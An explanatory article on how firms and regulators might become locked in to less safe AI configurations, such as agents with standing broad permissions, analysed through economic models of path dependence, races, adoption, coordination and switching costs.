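# Lock-in of less safe AI configurations by the firms that depend on them

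## What it means for a less safe AI configuration to be locked in

Firms sometimes keep using a technology long after they have learned of a safer one. Economists call the general phenomenon lock-in, and people who study AI risk have asked whether it could happen to the ways companies build and sell AI systems and the ways governments regulate them. The worry is that one approach wins early for reasons that have little to do with safety, firms come to depend on it for revenue, and they resist changing when someone shows that a safer approach would work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have documented a complete case of this in AI. The argument rests on economic models, the history of other technologies, and scattered observations of how AI companies behave.

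An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It can read mail, edit files, run code and pay invoices. Suppose a vendor sells an agent with broad standing permissions. The customer grants it access once to the entire mailbox, file store and accounting system, and that access never expires. Customers soon arrange their work around this. One has the agent reconcile the accounts overnight, when nobody is available to approve its actions. Another no longer employs the two clerks who used to move documents between systems. The vendor charges by the number of tasks that run unattended.

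The vendor is invented, but security agencies have written about the kind of product it sells. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, published guidance with partner agencies abroad that told organisations to introduce agents step by step, keep them to low-risk tasks and strictly control what they can access. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists privilege risks first among its five classes of risk. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that agents should not get broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security* describes a safer arrangement that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends, in which the agent gets the least access it needs for the shortest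 time, on temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke when the task is done. The joint guidance would also keep a human approval step for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Customers may be unable to accept these controls, since the overnight job would stop if a credential expired at midnight, or wait until morning if an action needed approval.

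### Terms and tests

A *configuration* is a way of building, deploying or regulating AI that can outlast any one product. It may be a model design, a default setting, a technical standard, a business model or a legal rule. In the example, it is the standing grant of broad access. The vendor may replace the agent's language model every few months and redesign the screens twice a year, but the configuration remains in place as long as the grant does.

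A configuration is *less safe* if it causes more expected harm than a workable alternative of similar usefulness. An agent that has never leaked anything can still be less safe, because expected harm includes the chance of a leak. It also includes harm to people who neither bought nor sold the agent, such as those whose medical letters are in a mailbox the agent can read. An agent with no access at all would be safest, but it doesn't count as an alternative because it isn't similarly useful. The alternative need not be another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that organisations also consider cutting back or dropping low-value repetitive processes, which may carry less risk than automating them.

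*Path dependence* means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on the present merits of the options. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, illustrate it with a road. Most drivers would rather keep right, but one early driver swerves left (perhaps round a puddle), the next sees him and concludes that left is the safe side, and in the end everybody drives on the left. An earlier article by the same two, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), gives the idea in terms of probability. Let Pₙ be the chance that the nth adopter picks option A, and Eₙ the choice that this adopter actually makes. Then

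Pₙ₊₁ = f(Pₙ, Eₙ, Eₙ₋₁, …, E₁),

so the whole record of past choices can bear on the next one. If the past choices drop out of the function, history does not matter.

*Lock-in* is narrower. It means that a configuration persists although a known alternative would be better for society even after society has paid the cost of switching. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which deals with the environmental risks of AI, takes it as the strict form of path dependency, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses it for the processes that make a choice difficult to reverse. On either usage a perfectly good choice can count as locked in, which makes the looser sense useless for a complaint about safety. Something has to be wrong with the choice as well. Four tests separate the cases:

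1. A workable safer alternative exists.
2. Switching to it would be worth the cost to society as a whole.
3. The people who could make or order the switch know this.
4. The switch still does not happen.

A vendor and its customers can knowingly keep a less safe configuration, even when switching would benefit society overall, if outsiders bear most of the harm. In an invented example, standing permissions cause $50 million of expected harm a year across all customers, and temporary ones cause $10 million. Temporary permissions also cost customers $15 million a year in lost convenience, and moving everybody over costs $60 million once. Over five years, switching avoids $200 million of harm and costs $135 million, so society ends up $65 million ahead. But if outsiders bear four fifths of the harm, the vendor and its customers avoid only $40 million of it between them and still pay the $135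 million, so switching leaves them $95 million worse off.

People disagree about what to include in the cost of switching. Engineering hours and retraining clearly belong. Revenue that the vendor loses to a rival with a safer agent is mostly a transfer from one firm to another, so it should hardly count as a cost to society, even if the vendor's loss is large. Liebowitz and Margolis insist that the cost of organising a switch counts like any other cost. If getting all the users to move together would cost more than the move is worth, then no feasible alternative exists and the market has not failed. They adopt the economist Oliver Williamson's standard of remediability, under which nobody has demonstrated a market failure until they can name a specific policy whose benefits exceed its costs, including administration. That seems a fair standard for proposals about AI, but if all resistance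 counts as a cost of organising, including lobbying by firms that profit from the current arrangement, then lock-in is ruled out by definition.

The test of persistence requires a time threshold. Customers who take eight months to change their credentials are merely slow. There is no theoretical basis for choosing an exact number of months, but the ordinary replacement cycle is a rough guide. If customers have renewed a product several times while a safer version was available, and the less safe configuration is still in place, delay is a poor explanation.

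The agent with standing permissions is only a candidate for lock-in. A workable alternative exists for many tasks, though perhaps not for the overnight accounts. The agencies evidently think standing access is dangerous, but nobody seems to have estimated what switching would cost and save across the whole market. The agencies' guidance is also only five months old.

### Which kind of path dependence the worry needs

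Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. They complain that writers establish one of the milder degrees, which is easy, and then draw conclusions that only the strongest would support. Their example is the contest between two home videotape formats, VHS and Beta. The table adds the example of the invented agent.

| Degree | The claim | Videotape | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
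| First | History shaped the outcome and did no harm | The formats were equally good and VHS won by chance | Broad and narrow permissions are equally safe, and the market happened to settle on broad ones |
| Second | People regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it | Beta proved better only after VHS had won | Attackers find an unforeseen way to abuse standing access, when moving away already costs more than it saves |
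| Third | People knew, or know now, of a better option that was worth its cost, and did not take it | Buyers could tell at the start that Beta was better, or everyone now sees that changing to Beta would pay, and VHS stays | Vendors and customers know that changing to temporary credentials would pay for society, and standing access stays |

The videotape versions are hypothetical. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that VHS in fact won on merit, because its larger cassette allowed a longer playing time.

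Only third-degree path dependence counts as lock-in under the four tests. The first two degrees are very common and explain much of what looks like stubbornness in firms. A company will keep running an old machine as long as that costs less than buying and running a new one, which Liebowitz and Margolis class as first-degree. Much of this blameless persistence comes from *sunk investment*, money that its owner cannot recover by changing course. An AI company that declines to rebuild a working system for a small gain in safety may be doing the same.

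The origin of the configuration can still be innocent. Suppose that nobody understood the danger of standing access when vendors settled on it. If people later come to understand the danger but do not switch, even though switching would be worth its cost, the case becomes third-degree, because Liebowitz and Margolis count a failure to make a worthwhile switch today as well as an avoidable mistake in the past. The present failure is the one that matters to anyone deciding what to do in 2026. The legal scholar Mark Roe, whose scheme Liebowitz and Margolis compare with their own, uses the term semi-strong path dependence for cases where the path is not the best but is no longer worth fixing.

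Both economists doubted that third-degree cases occur much in markets. In 1998 they found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in markets, and they disputed even the textbook example, the QWERTY keyboard. In theory, they argued, a better option left unused is a profit opportunity. The owner of the better technology can cut its price for early adopters, advertise, or lease the equipment, and recover the expense once users have switched. Lock-in can therefore persist only if someone knows which option is better but fails to profit from that knowledge.

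That reply is strong when the buyers themselves enjoy the improvement, as they do with a longer tape, but it is much weaker for safety. In the invented figures, most of the benefit of temporary credentials goes to people who are not customers, and a rival vendor cannot charge them for it. The market therefore lacks its usual means of correction. Liebowitz and Margolis concede something similar about politics and law, where nobody can profit from a better solution in quite the way an entrepreneur can, and where those who would gain often cannot pay off those who control the outcome. They say they are less confident that the law escapes lock-in than that markets do.

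### What the term does not cover

Much of the writing on AI and lock-in is about other kinds of lock-in, most often dependence on one vendor. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models how *switching costs*, meaning what a user or firm must spend or give up in order to move, weaken the customer's response to bad practice. A customer may monitor the vendor and find a fault, but the higher the switching costs, the less useful the finding is and the less reason the vendor has to fix anything. Dependence on a vendor can help keep a less safe configuration in place, but either can occur without the other. Customers might change vendors every year and find that every vendor sells agents with standing access, and a customer can also be locked in to a vendor whose product is as safe as any.

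A race between developers is also different from lock-in. Firms that fear coming second may skimp on safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI development as a race in 2016, in work that *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) cites. A race can explain why a careless choice won at the start, but lock-in would have to explain why that choice remains after the race is over and the winners have money to spend on something better.

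Some authors use the word for what happens to users. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (2026), mean by it that people lean on AI until they lose the skills to do without it, which leaves them exposed when a service fails or an adversary compromises it. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) puts a related idea into a formula. The benefit to one person of delegating work to AI, when n people already do so, is

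U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n,

where P is the quality of the results, C the effort they take and r the advantage of doing as others do. The paper assumes that P falls as n rises, because errors go unnoticed and people lose the ability to judge. It follows from the formula that delegation still becomes more attractive with each new user so long as r is larger than the fall in P per additional user divided by C. Results can get steadily worse while the habit spreads. Loss of skill of this kind raises the cost of switching and so may contribute to a lock-in, but it can also happen with the safest configuration available.

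Finally, writers on the far future often use "lock-in" to mean the fixing of values or of a political order for centuries or longer, perhaps by a regime that uses AI to keep itself in power. The lock-in discussed here is smaller in scale. A configuration that does avoidable harm for ten years meets the tests for lock-in, even if firms then stop using it.

### Two early candidates

In 2019, a participant in an online discussion among AI alignment researchers offered two examples of lock-in in AI research itself. The participant called both weak, and applying the tests shows why.

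One proposed example of lock-in is the programming language Python, in which researchers write almost all machine-learning code. They might have settled instead on OCaml, whose strict type-checking catches certain errors before a program runs. Python has persisted, and rewriting the field's libraries would be very expensive. The person who proposed the example thought it very unlikely that a lack of type safety would lead to an AI catastrophe, and unless switching prevented some large harm, its benefits would be small compared with the expense. The same person could not see, even in hindsight, how anyone might have nudged the field towards OCaml. Python in machine learning is probably a case of first-degree path dependence, or at worst second-degree.

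The other example directly concerns safety. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, called the reward. Researchers usually wrote the scoring rule by hand, but for complicated tasks it is hard to write one that captures what they want. The fear was that they would get used to working around this with makeshift rules. Software libraries would support hand-written rewards, textbooks would teach the workarounds, and the alternatives would seem strange, until somebody built a powerful and dangerous system the usual way.

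An alternative was already under discussion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed training a second model on user feedback and using it to supply the rewards while the agent learned by acting in its environment. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. In 2018 it was unclear whether the method's difficulties could be overcome at scale, so a workable alternative may not have existed. The example also fails the test of persistence. The discussion's author had expected researchers to flock to reward modeling if it was clearly shown to be better, and within a few years developers were routinely training chat assistants on people's comparisons of answers. Developers still use programmed checks to supply the reward in mathematics and coding, apparently on the merits, because a short test can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

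Neither example involved anyone with much to lose. No company's revenue depended on hand-written rewards, and a researcher who changed methods had to give up some habits and spend a few weeks on the switch. The stronger version of the worry concerns firms that would lose money by changing.

### The argument in five premises

1. Firms and users make their early choices among workable configurations on grounds other than safety.
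2. The configuration they choose gains a growing lead.
3. Firms come to depend on it.
4. Those firms can turn their stake into influence over rules and standards.
5. The turnover of products does not undo the result.

The opening premise is only that speed, price or familiarity decides which option wins. Sometimes the quick and cheap option will also be the safer one, and then the lock-in described in the rest of the argument protects a good outcome.

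An option's lead grows through *increasing returns*, which means that the option becomes more attractive as more people adopt or develop it. Programmers write connectors for agents that hold permanent keys, and consultants learn to install these agents, so each new customer finds more ready-made connectors and trained consultants than the last one did. An option's *installed base* is the users, products and complementary tools already committed to it. Without increasing returns, a vendor whose agents use temporary credentials could enter at any time and compete on equal terms.

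Dependence turns the firms that sell the configuration into *incumbents*, which already earn money from what is in use. The hypothetical vendor charges for each unattended task, so requiring human approval for every payment would directly reduce its income.

This argument differs from most of the economics of standards in its premise about political influence. *Interest-group entrenchment* occurs when those who profit from a configuration use political influence to keep the rules that favour it. If incumbents had no such influence, a government could order every vendor to change on the same day, and no vendor would lose ground to the others by complying. Jedlička describes a hypothetical political bloc in which employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure providers, whose livelihoods depend on the system's growth, join the entrepreneurs in defending it. Jedlička finds it equally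 plausible that people who lose work or autonomy to AI will organise against this bloc, and if that opposition were strong enough, the argument would fail at this step.

Lock-in also depends on *turnover*, the rate at which new products replace those in use. AI models last months, whereas reactors last decades, but a new model can still keep a less safe configuration. The *carry-over rate* is the chance that a new version keeps the configuration of the one it replaces. For example, a firm may replace the model but leave it inside the same less safe permission system. Jedlička suspects that early technical and governance choices leave "foundational imprints" that pass to later systems, including through training data and the rules that developers build in after training. If the carry-over rate turns out to be low, a regulator may do best to wait for new versions to replace the configuration.

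### Garfinkel's doubt

Doubts about this kind of lock-in predate most of the AI products in question. In a July 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that some design decisions last for decades. His example was Microsoft Windows, still a dominant operating system, with certain features and security flaws. He saw "some degree of path dependence" there, but he knew of no very clear case of a consequential decision about technology that could have gone either way and then stuck for a very long time. Asked about AI, he could imagine researchers settling on one method of building or testing systems, or on some minimum safety standard, and the choice carrying forward, though he called himself quite vague on what that would look like.

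Part of this doubt comes from the time scale. Garfinkel was asking what a person today could do for the very distant future, and he used the example of ancient Egypt, which dominated its region for thousands of years but has left little mark on the present world. Even if he is right about that, flawed software could do a great deal of damage over thirty years. He also acknowledged one reason AI might be different in the long run. If people embed their values and institutions in software and then step back from running things themselves, the software may prove harder to change than the institutions were.

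Windows passes the test of persistence, but its long life does not show that a safer, similarly useful system was available and worth the cost of moving everyone to it, and Garfinkel did not claim this. An operating system can also keep its name and its market while its makers repair its flaws, so the product's survival is poor evidence that any particular weakness has survived. Likewise, if firms are still selling AI agents in 2036, we will need to check what access the agents have to tell whether a less safe configuration has persisted.

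## How an early lead grows

Firms can't become locked in to a less safe configuration until it is ahead of the alternatives. Premise 1 is that firms first choose a configuration for reasons other than safety, and premise 2 is that the chosen configuration then gains a growing lead. Economists have modelled both steps in models small enough to check by hand, but there is much less evidence from AI.

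### Releasing before the tests are done

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) ask when competition makes firms release AI too early. Their model has two periods and two firms, each with a technology that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release in the first period, or test privately during it and decide in the second. Testing detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never flags a safe one, while release always reveals whether the technology is safe. A safe technology that has the market to itself earns 1 per period. An unsafe one costs its owner L in liability and does D in harm to society, where D may be far larger than L. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share k, when the other firm enters.

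The model is most informative when early release loses money on its own, that is, when the expected liability λL exceeds the expected profit 1 − λ. If testing is also perfect, the firms learn nothing from early release, and two firms maximizing their joint profit would both wait. They may release anyway, because the first to release keeps more customers. As an invented example, suppose λ = 0.52, L = 1 and k = 0.7, both periods count equally, and the two firms' risks have a correlation of 0.5. The paper's formulas then give each firm the following profits.

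| | Rival releases early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases early | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Firm waits | 0.23 | 0.30 |

Whatever the rival does, a firm earns more by releasing early. Both therefore do so and earn 0.28 each, when patience would have given them 0.30. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The general condition compares two quantities:

gain from going first = δ · p · (k − ½)

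loss from early release = λL − (1 − λ)

Here p is the probability that both technologies are safe and δ is the weight of the second period. Both firms release early if the gain exceeds the loss, and both wait if the gain is less than half the loss. In between, a firm wants to release early only if it expects its rival to, so either outcome can occur. In the example the loss is 0.04. The gain is 0.07 at k = 0.7, about 0.036 at k = 0.6 and 0.018 at k = 0.55, so a fairly small drop in the first mover's advantage takes the firms from a certain race to no race. A higher correlation between the firms' risks raises p and makes a race more likely.

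Competition can also cause delay. Suppose the two technologies share all their flaws, testing misses a quarter of unsafe technologies, and λ and k are both 0.6. If both firms released early, each would earn 0.10. If one waits while its rival releases early, the firm that waits earns 0.16, because it learns from the rival's experience at no risk, and the rival earns 0.04. Neither goes first, so both earn about 0.07. Choi and colleagues find that, with L = 1 and equally weighted periods, the typical distortion changes from a race to a delay as λ rises from one half, and that above about 0.73 neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate. Up to λ = 2/3, a large enough first-mover advantage turns the delay back into a race.

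"Too late" in these results means too late to maximize the firms' joint profit. When the harm to society is very large and the periods count about equally, society is better off if neither firm releases early, and a delay that costs the firms money benefits everyone else.

So premise 1 holds only if going first is worth a good deal, the risk is moderate, and a firm would not learn so much from a rival's release that it prefers to wait. Liability also matters, because even a firm with no competitor is too ready to release if L is less than D/(1 + C), where C is what consumers gain from a safe product.

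The model also has limits that matter for lock-in. Each firm decides only when to release a given technology. It cannot choose between a safe design and a less safe one, or spend money on making its technology safer. Most importantly, the model assumes that a technology that turns out to be unsafe leaves the market after the first period and does no more harm. The model can therefore explain why firms might release a technology carelessly, but not why a less safe technology would stay in use, which the argument for lock-in depends on.

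### Arthur's model of adoption

The best-known account of how a lead becomes permanent comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. He set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, but economists usually cite the 1989 journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the working paper, getting it into a journal took six years and 14 rewrites.

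Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each must permanently choose option A or option B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose an adopter gets a benefit of 10 from the preferred option and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the option chosen. The 0.1 represents increasing returns.

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if someone were tossing a coin. Now let A have a earlier adopters and B have b. A person who prefers B gets 10 + 0.1b from B and 8 + 0.1a from A, and so chooses A once

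a − b > 20.

When A's lead reaches 21, people of both types choose A, so the lead grows with every arrival from then on. The same happens for B if it gets 21 ahead. A standard result about random walks shows that one option is certain to reach this lead eventually, with equal chances for each here, and that it takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared). An observer who knew everybody's tastes and payoffs could predict that one option would take over, but not which one.

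Arthur's model contains no harm to third parties, but it is easy to add. Suppose each adoption of A causes 6 units of expected harm to outsiders and each adoption of B causes 1. Adopters judge their own interests correctly but don't count this harm, so their choices stay the same and A, the less safe option, still wins half the time. When A wins, society would have been better off by 5 units per adopter if everyone had chosen B, because tastes are evenly divided and the options are otherwise alike.

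Whether A's victory counts as lock-in under the four tests depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose A leads by 30 and all future adopters could move to B together. Those who prefer A would lose 5 each, 2 from giving up the option they like and 3 from joining the smaller group. Those who prefer B would lose 1. The average loss is 3, and outsiders would avoid 5 units of harm per adopter, so society would gain 2 per adopter. But each adopter would be worse off, so nobody moves, and A's victory counts as lock-in in the strict sense.

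Once the lead reaches 50, the average loss has also risen to 5 and society no longer gains by switching. A still causes the same harm with each adoption, but the situation has become what Mark Roe called semi-strong path dependence. In this example, switching stops being worthwhile only 29 adopters after A becomes unbeatable. Real markets won't follow these numbers, but it is probably true more generally that if nobody acts while a less safe option's lead is growing, the delay itself can remove the case for switching.

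The result depends on the bonus continuing to grow by 0.1 with each adopter. If it stopped growing after the first 15 adopters, it could never exceed 1.5, less than the difference of 2 in people's tastes. Everyone would then choose the option they preferred, and the two options would share the market indefinitely. Arthur accepts that options can coexist when their payoffs level off. He also assumes that adopters cannot wait, that they never replace what they chose, and that nobody owns either option or sets its price. The last two assumptions do not hold for AI products, since customers replace them often and companies sell them.

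Arthur thought that most real cases began differently. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have already adapted to it. He gave the programming language FORTRAN as one example. This version seems closer to the worry about AI agents, because standing permissions may have been harmless enough when an agent could do little with them.

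### Researchers follow the leader

In Arthur's model, adopters can't reverse their choice. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, shows that a lead can grow even when every user can switch in every period. His model has many sectors, each choosing between two technological paths, A and B, and sectors differ in which path suits them better. A fixed pool of researchers divides itself between the paths, and success on a path raises its quality by one step. The researchers on that path can sell the improvement for one period, after which anyone can use it for free.

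The two paths start level, and the researchers split evenly between them. Suppose A then gets one step ahead by luck. The totals that researchers can earn in the next period, in units of one quality step, are as follows.

| Outcome of the period's research | Earned on A, the leader | Earned on B, the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths advance | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Only the path in question advances | 1/2 | 1/4 |

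An advance on A improves a product that is already ahead, and researchers can sell it to most of the economy. An advance on B at best draws level with what A already offers for nothing, so it finds buyers only in the sectors that suit B. If half the researchers work on each path and each path has a one-half chance of success, a researcher on A can expect

½ · 5/12 + ½ · ½ ≈ 0.46,

while a researcher on B can expect

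½ · 1/6 + ½ · ¼ ≈ 0.21.

(The one-half chance of success on a path cancels out, because only half of all researchers share the proceeds.) Researchers therefore move from B to A, although neither they nor the users face any switching cost.

Researchers stop moving to A when crowding has reduced the return there to the level on B. Suppose, for example, that the chance of success on a path is √(s/2), where s is the share of researchers who work on it, so a path with half the researchers still has a one-half chance. About 86 per cent of researchers then end up on A. The probability that B catches up in the next period falls from 25 per cent under an even split to about 9 per cent, and the probability that A gets two steps ahead rises from 25 to about 48 per cent.

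None of these returns includes a term for harm, so the leading path would attract just as many researchers if it were the less safe one. Gans's historical example is the light-water nuclear reactor, which took the lead after the navy chose it for submarines.

Even a planner who cared only about the total benefit would put more than half of the researchers on the leader, because improving it benefits more sectors. With the square-root curve, and no harm on either path, the market's division is the best one. Gans finds that researchers concentrate too much when an extra researcher's effect on a path's chance of success, relative to the average researcher's, falls as the path gets more crowded. In that case, someone who leaves the lagging path for the leader damages the lagging path's prospects more than they improve the leader's, and has no reason to take the damage into account.

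Society can insure against harm on the leading path by developing the other path, or by advancing the leader so far that its benefits outweigh the harm. Gans considers the case where each path is as likely as not to be harmful, and where the chance of success is a power of research effort. Society should then spread its researchers more evenly than the market does only if the possible harm is at least one and a half quality steps. For smaller harms, it should concentrate them more. So a regulator who sees researchers crowding onto one design can't conclude from that alone that they should be elsewhere. The argument for moving them gets stronger when the harm is large, as it would be in the catastrophic cases people fear from AI.

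Researchers also have reasons unrelated to sales to keep using an established method. In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) argues that reviewers trained in such a method judge its rivals harshly, that grant agencies want preliminary results which new methods can't yet supply, and that researchers who spent years learning one set of techniques are reluctant to abandon them. These claims are plausible, but the essay is about science in general and relies on historical episodes, so it gives little idea of how strong these pressures are in AI.

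### The keyboard and the owner's reply

The standard illustration of Arthur's argument is the typewriter keyboard. In his account, the inventor Christopher Sholes settled on QWERTY in 1873 because it stopped the type bars from jamming. Remington built about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout and schools taught it. August Dvorak's rival keyboard of 1932 was reportedly 35 per cent faster, but hardly anyone adopted it.

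In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed records of typing experiments and studies by ergonomists, and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's design. If they are right, the most famous case of lock-in fails the first of the four tests, because there was no better alternative to adopt. Even so, Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* that people still widely cite QWERTY as the classic case.

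Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the theory, and that objection matters more here than the keyboard does. In *Should Technology Choice Be a Concern of Antitrust Policy?* (1996), they argue that models like Arthur's depend on restrictions that real choices seldom satisfy, and that a theory of entrenched incumbents has trouble explaining why compact discs replaced records or why graphical screens replaced typed commands. Arthur assumes that nobody owns either option, so his model leaves out the one person who could profit by organising a switch.

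The earlier example, in which A leads by 30, can show how much difference an owner makes. Suppose each option has an owner, both owners compete to sign up the next 1,000 adopters as a group, and the two options cost the same to supply. In the first case, B is better by 5 per adopter, and the adopters themselves enjoy the improvement. On average, each gains 5 from the better product and loses 3 by leaving the larger group, so the group values B at 2,000 more than A. B's owner can therefore make a profit at a price that A's owner cannot match without selling at a loss. In this case Liebowitz and Margolis are right, and the lead of 30 does not protect A's owner.

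Now suppose the improvement of 5 consists entirely of reduced harm to outsiders. Society still gains 2,000 from the switch, but the adopters get nothing in return for leaving the larger group, so B is worth 3,000 less to them than A. Whatever discount B's owner offers, A's owner can keep the customers with a smaller one. The outsiders would gain 5,000 and could in principle pay for the switch, but they are scattered, may not know they are affected, and each have a reason to let others pay.

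The objection is stronger when customers suffer part of the harm themselves. In this example, B's owner wins if customers receive more than 3 of the 5 units of benefit, or 60 per cent. A company has an obvious interest in safer permissions if an attacker could empty its accounts through an AI agent, but less if the agent leaks other people's medical letters, unless the law makes the company pay. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* treats people's habits of using AI as stable only until they notice enough errors to change them. Users are much less likely to notice harm to somebody else.

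Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that this is the same problem as pollution. Buyers ignore harm to outsiders whether or not anyone has a lead, and economists have long had remedies for that, such as a tax. I think this answer is partly right, but the lead changes how large the remedy needs to be.

At the start, a charge of just over 2 on each adoption of A would have led everyone to choose B. Once A leads by 50, the charge would have to exceed 7, which is more than the extra harm A does. Arthur likewise concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift an economy off a path it is locked in to.

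### Evidence from AI

Choi and colleagues assemble facts about AI markets that mostly concern leading firms. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and the improved model attracts more users. Portugal's competition authority stressed in 2024 that unusual requests are especially valuable for this, because developers cannot easily anticipate them. A company with a better model can also use it to build the next one. Google said in late 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. The computing power used for the largest models had also grown about tenfold a year for a decade, which leaves room for fewer competitors.

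Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, cited by Choi and colleagues, argue that the first of these effects, the advantage from user data, may be weaker where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping. Those are roughly the conditions under which Arthur's bonus levels off and two options can share a market.

These advantages, however large, belong to a firm and not to a configuration. A company with the most users and the best coding tools could bring both to a safer design, and might manage the change more easily than a poorer rival. Premise 2 needs evidence that the design itself becomes more attractive as more people use it.

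Choi and colleagues come closest to this when they discuss uniformity. They cite a 2022 Stanford report which found that developers adapted most of the best language systems from a small set of underlying models, so many products could inherit the same flaw. They also worry that a few companies in a race may set the research agenda, while academics lack the computing power and data to pursue anything else. That would concentrate research much as Gans's model predicts, but they do not measure whether it is happening. A proper test would compare how fast an established design and its rival run on current chips, measure how much software a change would make useless, and check whether the leader's share of research grows with its lead.

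The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network behind most leading language models, so it is an obvious design to test. Makers of chips and software have good reason to tune their products to whatever most customers run, and each such improvement makes the transformer harder to leave. But popularity doesn't make it less safe. To show that it is less safe, someone would have to name another design that does similar work and causes less expected harm. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Gans compares the safety of actual AI designs.

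Temporary credentials are a safer way to give AI agents permissions for many tasks, but there is no evidence here that less safe configurations have a growing lead over them. The vendor whose lead grew with each new customer was a hypothetical example, and only data on real vendors could show that the same thing is happening in the market.

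## Why customers who want a safer option may not move

A growing lead would matter much less if customers could leave a less safe configuration whenever they liked. Some have good reason to leave, such as a company whose AI agent could let an attacker empty its bank accounts. Two obstacles may still hold that company back. One is the cost of switching, which includes rewriting connectors, retraining staff and perhaps running the old and new systems side by side for a month. The other is that the safer option may only be worth having once enough other customers use it.

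Switching costs and coordination problems look alike from outside, because in both cases customers complain and stay. If a customer would move alone as soon as somebody else paid for the switch, the obstacle is the switching cost. If it would pay for the switch itself once everyone else had moved, the obstacle is coordination, and an agreed date might solve it at little expense.

### Waiting for somebody else to start

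The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed the coordination problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). Suppose two hospitals exchange records through AI agents with standing access to their systems. A newer kind of agent uses temporary credentials, but the exchange works well only if both hospitals use the same kind. The table gives each hospital's yearly benefit, with the first hospital's number first.

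| | Second hospital stays | Second hospital moves |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital stays | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| First hospital moves | 1, 3 | 6, 6 |

Both hospitals would gain 2 by moving together. A hospital that moves alone drops from 4 to 1, so if each expects the other to stay, both stay. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*.

They also showed that such payoffs alone don't trap an industry with full information and identical preferences. If the hospitals decide in turn and know each other's payoffs, the first one moves because it knows that the second, then choosing between 3 and 6, will follow.

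This changes if each hospital thinks there is an even chance that the other depends on unattended overnight jobs and would never move. Going first then brings a hospital either 6 or 1, an average of 3.5, which is less than the 4 it gets now. A hospital that waits can still follow later if the other one starts. Two willing hospitals will therefore both wait, and neither will find out that the other was willing. In this example, a hospital will go first only if it puts the chance of being followed above 60 per cent.

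Farrell and Saloner found that talking beforehand can remove the inertia when everybody wants the same thing, but can make it worse when preferences differ. Two hospitals can talk by telephone, but thousands of customers would need a more public signal to move together, which official security guidance might provide.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) describes the opposite failure, *excess momentum*, in which users move too readily. New users arrive over time and choose a system for their own benefit, ignoring the losses of people committed to the old one. Suppose 40 new firms each gain 2 by choosing a newer system, while 60 established firms each lose 3 because programmers stop maintaining the old connectors. The new firms choose the newer system even though their total gain of 80 is smaller than the established firms' total loss of 180. If the old system was safer, perhaps because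 it had been thoroughly tested and could do less damage, excess momentum makes the safety problem worse.

Coordination is probably the smaller obstacle to changing an AI agent's permissions. A company can shorten the life of its agent's credentials without asking its competitors. It does need an accounting package that issues short-lived credentials and a connector that can renew them, and one customer may be unable to persuade the makers of either to add these features. Most of the remaining work is internal, because the company has to find out what access the agent uses and reorganise the jobs that needed broader access.

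### When the threat to leave is weak

High switching costs may also make the product less safe. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson model a vendor that decides how easy its product will be to audit and how much to spend on reducing risk. A customer then buys the product and decides how closely to monitor it. If harm follows and there is evidence of the fault, a regulator penalises the vendor and the customer recovers part of its loss.

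Without switching costs, a customer that has evidence can recover a fraction δ of the loss. With a switching cost of s, it recovers only

δ/(1 + s),

because its threat to leave or demand compensation is less credible. At s = 9, it gets a tenth of what it would otherwise have got. Evidence is then worth less to the customer, so it monitors less. Fewer faults come to light, the vendor expects smaller penalties, and it spends less on preventing harm.

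In the numerical example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 when switching costs are high (s = 9) and to 0.27 when they are low (s = 1). The same formulas give about 0.42 if switching is impossible and 0.21 if it is free. Switching costs can double the risk in this example, but removing them still leaves more than a third of the 0.6 risk because evidence remains scarce.

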